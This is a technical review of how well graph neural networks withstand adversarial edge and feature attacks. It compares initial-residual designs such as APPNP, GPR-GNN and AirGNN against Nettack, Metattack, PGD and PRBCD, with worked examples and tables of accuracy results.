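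Real nodes are easier to attack than this one. First, their own features may be weak evidence. With an own value of 0.2 instead of 1, the score in the second model could fall to $0.12-0.4=-0.28$. Second, the propagation matrix $S$ gives more weight to neighbours that have few edges. Suppose that the two true neighbours have ten edges each, and that the attacker links the target to two nodes that had one edge each before the attack. The weights are then 0.20 for the target itself, 0.13 for each true neighbour and 0.26 for each false one. The weighted sum is −0.05, so two false edges are enough to flip the sign of a plain GCN step's result.

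The weights in a row of $S$ need not sum to 1 either, so the floor of 0.2 holds only for true averages. With $S$, even a weight of 0.6 on the node's own feature is too small once the attacker has attached twelve such low-degree neighbours.

### Which edges do the damage

The example assumes that false neighbours come from the other class. Zhu and colleagues proved that on homophilous graphs a harmful change must be of this kind, at least in a simplified model. Their model is a two-layer linear GNN that averages over each node and its neighbours. They assume that all nodes near the labelled ones have the same degree and the same share $h$ of neighbours in their own class, with the remaining neighbours spread evenly over the other classes. The attacker changes one edge after training. The damage is the drop in the target's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among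 the wrong classes.

If $h$ is at least $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, the margin drops only when the attacker links the target to a node of another class or cuts a link to a node of its own class. Many links between classes are harmless, though. Changes to the target's own edges do more harm than changes further away.

Nettack behaved as the theorem predicts. With a budget of one edge per target, it made 424 effective changes on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. All of them increased heterophily, and all but one added an edge.

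In theory, a new edge within a class can be the harmful kind on heterophilous graphs if both of its ends have many neighbours. In practice, Nettack picked low-degree nodes on these graphs too, almost always with one or two neighbours, and linked each target to a node that the GCN had assigned to a different class.

### What more weight on the node itself buys

A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues is the formal counterpart of the example. It compares a layer that averages over the node and its neighbours with a layer that sets the node's own weight separately:

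$$\big((1-\alpha)D^{-1}A+\alpha I\big)XW.$$

In a single layer, the node's current representation is its input, so $\alpha$ acts as a residual weight. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the plain average is the special case $\alpha=1/(d+1)$. By the theorem, if $h>1/C$ and $\alpha>1/(d+1)$, one harmful edge change lowers the margin by strictly less than it does under the plain average. The printed condition uses the degree of the node at the other end of the changed edge, but the weight that the plain average gives the target node depends on the target's own degree. The two conditions are the same when all nodes have equal degree.

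The expression in their proof simplifies, for one added edge to another class, to a drop in margin of

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d\,\big[C\,(h+\alpha(1-h))-1\big]},$$

from a starting margin of 1. With seven classes, $h=0.8$ and four neighbours, roughly the situation in Cora, the plain average loses 0.25 per false edge. At $\alpha=0.6$ the loss is 0.11, and at $\alpha=0.9$ it is 0.03.

The theorem is stated for a two-layer network, but its proof covers only a single layer. The proof also holds the other neighbours' weights fixed when the new edge is added, which ignores dilution. The most important simplification is that all nodes of a class have identical features. A model that ignored the graph would then classify every node correctly and edge attacks could not affect it, so the best choice is $\alpha=1$. The theorem therefore supports the claim that weight on the node itself limits the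 damage, but it does not show how much that weight lowers accuracy on a clean graph.

Under strong heterophily, giving more weight to a node's own features can make an added edge more harmful. In an example with five classes, a node has 20 neighbours, none in its own class. The plain average gives the node itself a weight of 0.048, and adding one edge to its own class lowers the margin by 0.25. With a weight of 0.1, the same edge lowers the margin by 0.36. The absence of the node's own class among its neighbours helps identify its class, and a small share of its own features obscures that signal.

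### Accuracy after Nettack and Metattack

Zhu and colleagues tested trained networks on real features. They attacked three sets of 60 nodes per dataset with Nettack, giving each target a budget equal to its number of neighbours. They drew the targets at random, because the usual selection keeps only nodes that a GCN classifies correctly on clean data, which favours the GCN. With Metattack, they changed 20% of all edges. Neither attack changed the node features. All models had two layers and were trained on 10% of the nodes.

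Two models in the comparison are new here, and both add the input back at every step. CPGNN starts from each node's own class estimate. At each step it uses a learned matrix to adjust the neighbours' estimates for which classes tend to link, then adds the node's initial estimate. FAGCN adds a multiple of the input to a weighted sum over neighbours. Low-rank cleaning is a separate defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its few strongest patterns, which removes many of Nettack's edges.

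The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent, on the target nodes for Nettack and on the whole test set for Metattack.

| Model | Nettack: clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Metattack: clean | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 83.1 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 48.3 |
| FAGCN | 83.3 | 38.9 | 26.1 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 60.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 54.7 |
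| H2GCN | 82.8 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| CPGNN | 81.7 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 74.6 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 67.8 | 58.3 | 72.9 | 72.8 | 62.6 |
| MLP | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GraphSAGE with low-rank cleaning | 77.2 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 |

The Nettack scores vary by several points between the three sets of targets, so gaps of five points or fewer are weak evidence. Every model that gives the node's own features a separate path did better than the GCN under poisoning, with both attacks. H2GCN and GraphSAGE scored roughly twice as high as the GCN under Nettack without losing clean accuracy, which is the clearest evidence for the design.

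The MLP, however, is hard to beat. Under Nettack poisoning it outscored every graph model that lacked a purpose-built defence. Under Metattack poisoning only CPGNN beat it, by ten points. CPGNN's result is the best evidence in the table that a network can add the input back and still benefit from a damaged graph.

Metattack at prediction time barely lowered any model's accuracy, as Zügner and Günnemann had already found for the GCN. The GCN kept 81.3% accuracy and APPNP, as configured here, 72.8%, so the GCN is the better choice of the two if this is the only kind of attack expected.

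### How much of APPNP's gain comes from ignoring the graph

Zhu and colleagues report that the design gains up to 40 points on homophilous graphs. That figure is APPNP's lead over the GCN under Nettack poisoning on Cora. APPNP's residual weight explains much of the gain. They chose it from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and used 0.9 on all datasets. With two propagation steps, this gives the node's own MLP output a weight of 90%, its immediate neighbourhood 9% and the two-step mixture 1%.

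A residual weight of 0.9 is far above the range that Klicpera and colleagues found best, and the resulting model is ten points less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph. It is close to an MLP, which doesn't use the graph and beats the GCN by 46 points after the attack, a gain at least as large as APPNP's.

The remaining 10% of graph influence raised accuracy on the targets by eight points before the attack and lowered it by six points afterwards. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many nodes an attacker would target. If the untargeted nodes keep their clean accuracy, the Cora figures imply that APPNP would have higher overall accuracy than the GCN once the attacker targets more than about a fifth of the nodes, and higher than H2GCN above about a third. The comparison under attack includes only a residual weight of 0.9, so it doesn't show whether a moderate value would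 be a better compromise.

As the example shows, false neighbours can do harm even with a 10% share if the target's own features only weakly favour the right class. The effect was largest on FB100, a university friendship network in which the task is to predict each person's reported gender. The MLP classified only 58% of the targets correctly there, so the features are weak evidence. An average person has about 77 friends, and the attacker could add as many false ones. If each false friend had only one other friend, their weights in the target's row of $S$ would sum to about 3.6. APPNP multiplies that by 0.1, which still leaves 0.36, compared with 0.9 for the target's own features. Poisoning cut APPNP's accuracy from 58.9% to 36.7%, and the GCN classified none of the targets correctly.

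Poisoning can also lower accuracy in a way that the residual does not prevent. On Citeseer, when APPNP was trained on the clean graph and Metattack's changes were applied only at prediction time, its accuracy was 69.5%, almost exactly its clean score. When it was trained on the altered graph, it reached only 49.7%, level with the GCN and 18 points below the MLP. The changed edges barely affected the predictions of the model trained on the clean graph, so the loss almost certainly came through training.

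A side experiment on a GCN with low-rank cleaning isolates the weight on the node itself better than the comparison between models does. One version of this GCN, from a widely used software library, adds self-loops after the low-rank approximation, and the other adds them before. Adding them afterwards leaves a much larger weight on each node itself. On Citeseer, with a rank-5 approximation, the average self-weight was 22 times the average of the other entries when self-loops were added afterwards, compared with nine times when they were added before.

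With rank 50, the version with heavier self-weights scored 48.3% under Nettack poisoning on Citeseer, against 28.9% without them. On Cora the scores were 61.7% and 53.3%. On clean data the gaps were only seven and three points, so the heavier self-weights helped more under attack. On FB100 they lowered the score from 23.3% to 16.7%.

This also affects the best result in the table. Zhu and colleagues credit the separate path in GraphSAGE with an 18-point gain over a cleaned GCN on Cora, but their baseline was the version with lighter self-weights. The version with heavier self-weights reached 67.8% with rank 10, which reduces the gain to about four points.

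### Why GPR-GNN did not keep its input

GPR-GNN can assign any weight to the unpropagated features, yet it scored only three points above the GCN under Nettack poisoning. Zhu and colleagues attribute such variation to architectural differences but do not elaborate. The way the model learns its weights may explain the result more fully.

In GPR-GNN, $\alpha$ normally sets only the initial hop weights, which training then adjusts to fit the labels. $\alpha$ was also 0.9 here, so the model probably began with most of its weight on the input. Neighbours are very informative on a homophilous graph, and GPR-GNN's clean accuracy of 82.2%, 18 points above the MLP's, suggests that it learned to rely on them heavily. A prediction-time attack changes the edges after training has set these weights, and GPR-GNN's accuracy under this attack was 29.4%.

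GPR-GNN was retrained on the poisoned graph, so it could adjust its hop weights, but it uses the same weights for all nodes. Nettack changes a few edges around its target and leaves the rest of the graph informative, so weights that suit most nodes will not protect the attacked one. Metattack damages enough of the graph for training to adjust the weights, and on Cora GPR-GNN beat the GCN by 16 points under this attack. On Citeseer it fell 14 points below the GCN, so the learned weights were not a reliable defence against Metattack either.

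Shared weights cannot be the full explanation, because H2GCN's classifier also uses the same weights for every node and scored 17 points higher under Nettack poisoning. One difference is that H2GCN keeps a node's own features in separate columns, which the classifier can weight separately, whereas GPR-GNN adds all hops together before it classifies the node.

An initial residual does not guarantee robustness either. FAGCN adds the input back at every layer and reached only 26.1%. In APPNP, a residual weight of $\alpha$ leaves the neighbours a share of $1-\alpha$. FAGCN does not link the two, so its neighbour sum keeps its full size and can outweigh the restored input. CPGNN's neighbour term is also unscaled, but CPGNN held up much better, perhaps because of its learned matrix. Results for the four models that add the input back in some form spanned 37 points under the same attack, from GPR-GNN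 to APPNP.

### Attacks designed against the model

Zhu and colleagues' results all come from transferred attacks. Nettack rates each candidate edge by how far it raises the highest-scoring wrong class above the original class in a surrogate GCN (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*). The surrogate has neither a residual connection nor a cleaning step.

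Mujkanovic and colleagues adaptively attacked seven defences, including a GCN that cleans the graph with a low-rank approximation. Nettack wastes its budget against this defence because the approximation filters out most of the edges it adds. The defence is also hard to attack by following gradients, because the gradients through the approximation are unstable.

They avoided both problems by keeping the low-rank version of the clean graph fixed and adding each candidate edge, weighted by how well it aligned with the graph's strongest patterns. Edges that score well remain after the cleaning, and links to high-degree nodes were especially effective. The first working version took about three days. On Cora-ML, the defended model's accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change only 2% of the edges.

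The 71.7% for GraphSAGE with low-rank cleaning is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about the cleaning. Once false edges get through the filter, only GraphSAGE's separate path remains as protection, and GraphSAGE alone scored 36.7% against ordinary Nettack.

The seven defences did not include APPNP or GCNII. The most similar defence was GRAND, which averages features over several hops, classifies each node with an MLP, and trains on copies of the data with some features randomly set to zero. Under adaptive attack, it kept part of its advantage over a plain GCN, more on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, but less than its developers had reported.

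A fixed residual should hold up better than a filter, because an attacker can choose false edges that the filter fails to detect, while the residual weight doesn't depend on detection. In the one-node example, a weight of 0.6 keeps the score above 0.2 for every set of neighbours, even if the attacker knows the weight. The attacker's best edge is the same against the plain average and the weighted one, because both depend on the neighbours in the same way.

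This argument covers only attacks at prediction time, on models that take true averages and give the input a weight above one half. It does not apply to GPR-GNN, GraphSAGE or H2GCN, which learn their weights on the input in training, and it is of little use for APPNP at its usual input weight of 0.1. An existing attack could test it. For single targets, Mujkanovic and colleagues got their strongest results mostly from a brute-force attack that tries every possible edge change at each step and keeps the most harmful one. The attack needs no gradients, so it would work on APPNP unchanged. Within a budget of twice the target's degree, their attacks succeeded on virtually all targets of the models they tested.

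Mujkanovic and colleagues' score for attacks on the whole graph only counts results up to the point where a model's accuracy falls to that of an MLP. APPNP as Zhu and colleagues configured it would also score poorly, because it was less accurate than the MLP on both Cora and Citeseer under Metattack poisoning. Among the defences they tested, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to edge changes, and the more accurate models tended to be more robust. A large residual weight does involve such a trade-off, because it gains robustness by giving up part of what the edges contribute.

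### Models that can bypass the graph

Two designs from 2025 let a prediction avoid the graph without fixing in advance how much of the input to restore at each step. One of them, MetSelect, can classify a node from layer 0, which holds only the node's own features. Sharma and colleagues tested it on Cora and Citeseer using Metattack, transferred from a surrogate GCN, which flipped up to half as many links as the graph contained. A GCN with MetSelect scored up to 30 points higher on the test nodes than a plain GCN. At the highest attack budgets, the plain GCN could not fit its training labels, but the GCN with MetSelect could.

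The obvious explanation is that attacked nodes moved to layer 0, but the published layer choices are for clean graphs, where most nodes in Cora and Citeseer used layer 2. In Zhu and colleagues' Cora test with a 20% budget, the MLP beat the GCN by 33 points, so a switch to the node's own features could account for all 30 points of MetSelect's gain. A comparison with an MLP at each budget would show whether MetSelect recovers anything more.

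GCN-MLP, from *Less is More* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025), computes two representations of every node, one with a two-layer GCN and one with a one-layer MLP that never uses the graph. Training uses no labels and pushes each node's two representations to point in the same direction. The final representation is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights or weights tuned on validation data, and a linear classifier learns the classes from it. Changing edges at prediction time cannot alter the MLP's representation.

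With equal weights, the model is exactly at the boundary in the one-node example, where false neighbours can almost cancel the node's own evidence. Clean graphs also contain such nodes, since some papers cite only papers on other topics. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on these nodes separately. GCN-MLP reached 39.1% on Cora and 54.1% on Pubmed, compared with 36.3% and 43.4% for GraphACL, a strong method that is also label-free. The gain on Cora is small. These papers may also have unusual word features, so their neighbours may not cause all of the errors.

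On the clean Cora graph, GCN-MLP scored 77.3%, against 84.2% for GraphACL, a loss similar to APPNP's. Under transferred Metattack edges, it trailed GraphACL at first but overtook it as the share of changed edges rose towards 25%.

In the more demanding tests, the attacker had full access to the trained model. Zhao and colleagues used two such attacks, PGD and PRBCD. PGD treats every possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, follows the model's gradients and then rounds the result to a set of changes within the budget. PRBCD works similarly on random blocks of edges, which saves memory. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the attacker could make changes of up to 15%. For comparison, it includes the best of seven rival methods under PRBCD.

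| Dataset | GCN-MLP, clean | GCN-MLP, PGD | GCN-MLP, PRBCD | Best rival, PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 93.4 | 90.6 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| Texas | 78.4 | 75.7 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Wisconsin | 85.1 | 81.0 | 73.5 | 60.6 |
| Cornell | 73.8 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 44.1 |

The Photo results are the most informative, because its graph is homophilous and a model that ignored it would lose accuracy. Several competing models fell from above 90% to below 30% accuracy on Photo. The other three graphs are small and heterophilous, and most of their nodes did best with no propagation in Sharma and colleagues' tests, so the MLP branch probably supplies most of the accuracy on them. The comparison doesn't include a plain MLP to confirm this.

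On Photo, the scores under the two attacks differ by 15 points for the same model and budget. PRBCD evidently found much more harmful changes than PGD did, and a better-tuned attack might find worse ones, so 75.4% is an upper limit on the model's robustness. Both attacks changed node features as well as edges. The MLP branch takes the altered features directly as input, so the scores reflect both the benefit of bypassing false edges and the harm of using false features.

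## Corrupted features: what the residual carries along

An attacker who changes a node's own features corrupts the same features that an initial residual restores. In the example with false neighbours, the node's own value was +1, and a large weight on it kept the prediction correct. Suppose the attacker instead leaves the edges alone and changes that value to −1, while the node's two neighbours stay at +1. The plain average over the node and its neighbours is $(-1+1+1)/3$, or +0.33, which still gives the right class. A weight of 0.6 on the node's own feature gives $-0.6+0.4$, or −0.2, which gives the wrong class.

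### How much corruption a node can absorb

If a node's feature is corrupted to $-c$ and its $d$ neighbours all have the value +1, the plain average is $(d-c)/(d+1)$, so the prediction flips once $c$ exceeds $d$. With a fixed weight $w$ on the node's own feature, the average is $(1-w)-wc$, and the prediction flips once $c$ exceeds $(1-w)/w$, regardless of the number of neighbours. This threshold is 0.67 for a weight of 0.6 and 9 for a weight of 0.1.

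For $c=1$, the prediction holds only if $w$ is below one half. In the earlier example, a node needed a weight of at least one half to withstand any number of false neighbours, so no fixed weight gives full protection against both attacks.

A fixed weight also removes a protection that well-connected nodes otherwise have. In a plain average, a node with $d$ neighbours contributes a share of $1/(d+1)$ to its own average, so corrupting the features of a node with 99 neighbours hardly moves its average. With a fixed weight of 0.6, the corrupted share would be the same at every node. Well-connected nodes also resist edge attacks better. When Ngo and colleagues changed edges to attack undefended models, the models misclassified only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes, while low-degree nodes were much more vulnerable.

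The residual helps when the corrupted features belong to a neighbour. If one of the two neighbours has the value $-c$ and the node itself is intact, the plain average turns negative once $c$ exceeds 2. With a weight of 0.6 on the node's own feature, the score is $0.8-0.2c$, which stays positive until $c$ reaches 4.

Feature attacks are often easier to carry out than structural ones. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, note that users of a social network largely control their own data, and can for example fake a location tag, but can rarely alter the graph that the operator builds from it. In one of their tests, a gradient-based feature attack cut accuracy on Cora from 92.0% to 31.9%. Accuracy stayed at exactly 31.9% when they raised the budget fivefold, which suggests that the network was assigning every paper to the largest class. The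 evidence is weak, because they report 1.0% in another table for what appears to be the same attack at a smaller budget. Neither of the two architectures they tested had an initial residual.

### Noise with and without a residual

In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, the main study of how residuals behave under feature corruption, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) replaced the features of 10% of the nodes in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They ran APPNP, GCNII and the GCN, each with and without residual connections, at depths of up to 16 layers. To deepen APPNP, they kept the two-layer MLP and added only propagation steps. They drew the set of corrupted nodes ten times and measured accuracy separately on corrupted and normal nodes.

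Without a residual, accuracy on normal nodes fell beyond two layers for the GCN and GCNII and beyond ten for APPNP. On corrupted nodes, accuracy first rose considerably with depth and declined only later. With a residual, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth, except for the GCN, whose kind of residual Liu and colleagues consider unsuitable. On corrupted nodes, it rose only slightly before it fell.

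Random features usually differ sharply from those of a node's neighbours, and propagation damps such differences the most. A corrupted node therefore takes on its neighbours' values, which on a homophilous graph are good evidence of its class. The residual counteracts this smoothing because it restores noise along with signal.

The size of the noise matters too. A vector of standard normal noise covering the 1,433 words in Cora's vocabulary has a length of about 38, while the feature vector of a paper containing 20 of those words has a length of about 4.5. By the calculation above, with a residual weight of 0.1, the usual value in APPNP, a corrupted value outweighs the neighbours' values when it is more than nine times their size. Even that weight could therefore be too large for noise on this scale.

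*Residual or Gate?* (2019) had earlier provided similar evidence. It compared three-layer networks on a dataset of protein interactions, replacing each node's features with Gaussian noise at a set probability. Networks with gates, learned units that control how much of the earlier representation passes on, distinguished noisy features better than networks with residual connections. The gated attention networks beat the ordinary GAT by a large margin, whether or not the GAT had a residual connection.

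### An unsquared distance from the input

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep the residual for normal nodes and weaken it for corrupted ones. Lowering $\alpha$ cannot do this, since it is the same for every node. They changed the objective behind APPNP, which adds the squared distance from the input to the Dirichlet energy. Squaring makes a large departure from the input very costly, so a badly corrupted input pulls hardest on the result. Their model, AirGNN, leaves the distance unsquared:

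$$\lambda\sum_i\|z_i-h_i\|+(1-\lambda)\,E(Z).$$

Here $h_i$ is the MLP's output for node $i$, $z_i$ is the node's representation, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1 (not an eigenvalue) that balances the two terms. The change resembles replacing a mean with a median. Moving an outlier further out shifts the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances to a set of numbers, but not the median, which minimises the sum of unsquared distances.

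The unsquared distance has a kink where $z_i=h_i$, so it has no slope there and ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly. AirGNN uses proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the smooth term and then solves a small exact minimisation for the other. With step size $\gamma$, the gradient step on the energy gives

$$Y=Z-2\gamma(1-\lambda)(I-S)Z .$$

The second part chooses, for each node separately, the point $z$ that minimises

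$$\lambda\|z-h_i\|+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|z-y_i\|^2 .$$

The best $z$ must lie on the straight line between $h_i$ and $y_i$, because any point off the line is further from both than some point on it. Let $r$ be the distance between $h_i$ and $y_i$, and let $s$ be the distance of $z$ from $h_i$. The expression becomes $\lambda s+(r-s)^2/2\gamma$, which is smallest at $s=r-\gamma\lambda$, or at $s=0$ if that number is negative. Dividing $s$ by $r$ gives the fraction of the way from the input to the aggregated value, which Liu and colleagues call the adaptive score $\beta_i$. The whole update takes three lines:

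$$Y=\big(1-2\gamma(1-\lambda)\big)Z^{(k)}+2\gamma(1-\lambda)\,S Z^{(k)},$$

$$\beta_i=\max\!\left(1-\frac{\gamma\lambda}{\|y_i-h_i\|},\;0\right),$$

$$z_i^{(k+1)}=(1-\beta_i)\,h_i+\beta_i\,y_i .$$

The residual weight of node $i$ is $1-\beta_i$. It is small when the value aggregated from the neighbourhood is far from the node's input, and 1 when the two are closer than $\gamma\lambda$. Each step therefore moves the aggregated value back towards the input by at most $\gamma\lambda$. APPNP moves it back by $\alpha$ times the distance between the two, which has no upper limit.

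At $\gamma=1/(2(1-\lambda))$, the setting in the experiments, the first line reduces to $Y=SZ^{(k)}$. Liu and colleagues proved that the update converges to the minimum of the objective at this step size unless $S$ has an eigenvalue of −1, which the self-loops rule out. The extra lines add only one short calculation per node, and the model has no learned parameters beyond APPNP's.

### The corrupted node under both rules

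The example with two neighbours held at +1 and an average over the three nodes shows the difference. At $\lambda=0.5$, the step size is 1 and the maximum pull $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.5.

The corrupted node starts at −1. The first average is 0.333, which is 1.333 away from the input, so $\beta$ is $1-0.5/1.333 = 0.625$. The new value is −0.167. The next average is 0.611, and the value moves to +0.111. The value eventually settles at +0.25, where $\beta$ is 0.714. With a fixed residual weight of 0.5, it settles at −0.2.

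| Node's own input | Fixed $\alpha=0.1$ | Fixed $\alpha=0.5$ | AirGNN, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (clean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.71 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.43 | −1.40 | 0.25 |
| −10 | −0.57 | −5.60 | 0.25 |

In this setting, AirGNN clips the input to the range 0.25 to 1.75, so once a corrupted value is outside that range, moving it further out has no additional effect. With a fixed residual weight, even a small one, a large enough corruption always dominates the output.

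The range depends on $\lambda$, and at $\lambda=0.6$ its lower end is −0.125, so the corrupted node is misclassified. The prediction is correct only while $\lambda$ is below $4/7$ (about 0.57), and the update does not adjust $\lambda$ to the strength of the neighbours' evidence.

### Results on noisy and attacked features

Liu and colleagues trained every model on clean data and then corrupted up to 30% of the test nodes, chosen at random. They ran AirGNN with ten propagation steps and tuned the residual weights of APPNP and GCNII so that the comparison did not depend on default settings. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, AirGNN was clearly more accurate on corrupted nodes than GCN, GAT, APPNP and GCNII. It also did better on normal nodes, which they attribute to less noise reaching those nodes from corrupted neighbours.

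The attacks used Nettack to alter the features of 40 random test nodes, changing up to 80 feature dimensions per node. This is a large budget, since Nettack's original allowance of a node's degree plus two would permit only six changes for a node with four neighbours. AirGNN was again the most accurate, and its lead grew with the budget. The MLP was the most fragile model, although it had outscored almost every graph model under structural attacks.

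The average residual weights at the last step show how the mechanism works. The noise results are for graphs with 10% of their nodes corrupted, and the attack results are for 80 changed dimensions.

| Dataset | Noise: corrupted nodes | Noise: normal nodes | Attack: corrupted nodes | Attack: normal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| Citeseer | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.070 | 0.311 |
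| Pubmed | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.174 |

On Cora, noisy nodes had on average about a fortieth of the residual weight of normal nodes. Nodes attacked with Nettack had about a sixth, so the attack was harder to distinguish from ordinary variation than random noise was. Liu and colleagues suggest using $\beta$ to detect tampered nodes. These averages don't show how well that would work, because a detector's false alarms depend on how much the scores of individual normal and tampered nodes overlap.

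Clean accuracy did not suffer. It was 83.9% on Cora against APPNP's 84.2%, and AirGNN was slightly ahead on Citeseer and Pubmed.

### How much the adaptive weight adds

APPNP with its usual residual is a weak baseline here because the residual causes the damage. The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* makes the more informative comparison, with APPNP without a residual, which is AirGNN at $\lambda=0$. The table shows accuracy on Cora in per cent.

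| Corrupted share | Nodes scored | APPNP with residual | APPNP without residual | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Corrupted | 16.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| 5% | Normal | 77.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 10% | Corrupted | 17.0 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| 10% | Normal | 71.2 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | Corrupted | 17.8 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| 30% | Normal | 53.0 | 49.7 | 52.7 |

With the residual, APPNP classified about one in six corrupted nodes correctly, little better than a random guess among seven classes. Removing the residual raised that to 44% at a corruption rate of 10%, slightly above AirGNN's 43%. AirGNN's gain on corrupted nodes therefore comes almost entirely from suppressing the residual there, and plain propagation does the same without any extra mechanism.

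The adaptive weight adds about three points on normal nodes at low corruption rates. Across all nodes, it led plain propagation by 2.8 points at 10% corruption and by 0.3 points at 25%. The scores vary by two to four points between draws of corrupted nodes, so some of these gaps are small relative to that variation.

Plain propagation is a strong baseline partly because it ran for only ten steps. Beyond about that depth, APPNP without a residual loses accuracy on normal nodes, so AirGNN's advantage should grow in deeper models. The fixed residual also helped normal nodes when nearby nodes were corrupted, raising accuracy on normal nodes by 1.2 points at 5% corruption and 3.3 points at 30%.

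AirGNN also needs a suitable $\lambda$. On five further datasets, including Ogbn-arxiv, it did much better than the alternatives on corrupted nodes at moderate noise levels, but its accuracy fell quickly when the share of noisy nodes was very high. Liu and colleagues attributed this to choosing $\lambda$ on clean data. On Coauthor CS, a co-authorship network of computer scientists, retuning $\lambda$ on corrupted validation data restored much of the loss. Similarly retuning APPNP's $\alpha$ improved overall accuracy, but accuracy on the corrupted nodes remained far lower. An operator who does not know the level of corruption cannot tune for it, so the results with $\lambda$ chosen on clean data are more realistic.

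### When the neighbours are wrong

AirGNN lowers a node's residual weight whenever the node disagrees with its neighbours. The rule does not distinguish a false feature from false neighbours. Consider a clean node at +1 with two true neighbours at +1 and $m$ false ones at −1, all held fixed. With $\lambda=0.5$ and true averages, AirGNN's update settles at

$$\frac{7-m}{2(2+m)}$$

for one or more false neighbours. It is zero at seven false neighbours and negative at eight.

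| False neighbours | Fixed $\alpha=0.1$ | Fixed $\alpha=0.5$ | AirGNN, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Unlimited | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

These figures are calculated from the update formula, not measured in experiments. AirGNN does better than a fixed weight of 0.1 throughout. With two false neighbours it also does better than a fixed weight of 0.5, because it keeps the node's input when the disagreement is small. With many false neighbours, it gives up the node's correct input, whereas a fixed weight of 0.5 does not.

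The real model uses $S$, which gives more influence to neighbours with few edges. If the two true neighbours have ten edges each and the false ones have two, four false neighbours are enough to flip the prediction. That is within Nettack's usual budget for a node with two neighbours.

An attacker who can change both features and edges needs to change even less. In this example, a single false neighbour has no effect on the clean node. If the attacker also sets the node's own input to −1, the same neighbour brings the result down to −0.33, while plain propagation would still give +0.33. Liu and colleagues say that this combination is untested and that AirGNN's behaviour on heterophilic graphs is unclear. The formula gives reason for concern about such graphs, because a clean node at +1 whose two genuine neighbours are both at −1 settles at −0.25, as if its own feature were false.

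Wu and colleagues included AirGNN in a comparison of GNN architectures under structural attacks and retrained it on the altered graphs. It held up well against Metattack on Cora and Citeseer with up to 10% of edges changed, but its accuracy dropped noticeably on Pubmed under Nettack, which made two or four changes per target. This pattern fits the example, since Nettack concentrates its false edges on one node and Metattack spreads them over the graph.

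Some defences against false edges depend on reliable features, whereas AirGNN uses edges to assess features. GNNGuard, for example, reduces the influence of edges between nodes with dissimilar features. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) altered 10% of the edges with Metattack and added noise to the features. GNNGuard scored 61.0% on Cora and 32.2% on Cora-ML, while the undefended GCN scored 76.7% and 63.3%. The experiment did not include AirGNN. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, because the GCN did worse in the paper's main noise test (68.4%) even though the noise there was supposedly ten times weaker.

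### Later tests and successors

Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested AirGNN against attacks on the features alone, comparing it with their own defence, GCORN. GCORN is a GCN with no initial residual and with weight matrices kept close to orthonormal, so that they hardly stretch any vector. The attacks were Gaussian noise at two strengths, PGD and Nettack. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each attack.

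| Dataset | Model | Weaker noise | Stronger noise | PGD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 68.4 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Cora | AirGNN | 73.5 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| Cora | GCORN | 77.1 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 68.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 49.2 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | AirGNN | 66.5 | 62.7 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | GCORN | 69.1 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 |

In tests by another group, AirGNN beat the plain GCN in 17 of the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, which confirms its main claim. The three exceptions were all on Ogbn-arxiv, where it fell 12 points behind the GCN under PGD. Noise and PGD barely affected the GCN on this dataset, so AirGNN had little to repair and any loss from its design would show. GCORN outscored AirGNN in 19 of the 20 cases. GCORN's developers ran the comparison, but the result suggests that controlling the weights can protect against feature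 attacks at least as well as controlling the residual.

*Elastic GNN*, a model from 2021, applies the unsquared penalty to differences across edges instead of the distance from the input, so a few neighbours can differ sharply. In the same tests with weaker noise, it scored 72.5% on Cora, about the same as AirGNN, and 58.9% on Citeseer, where AirGNN scored 64.6%.

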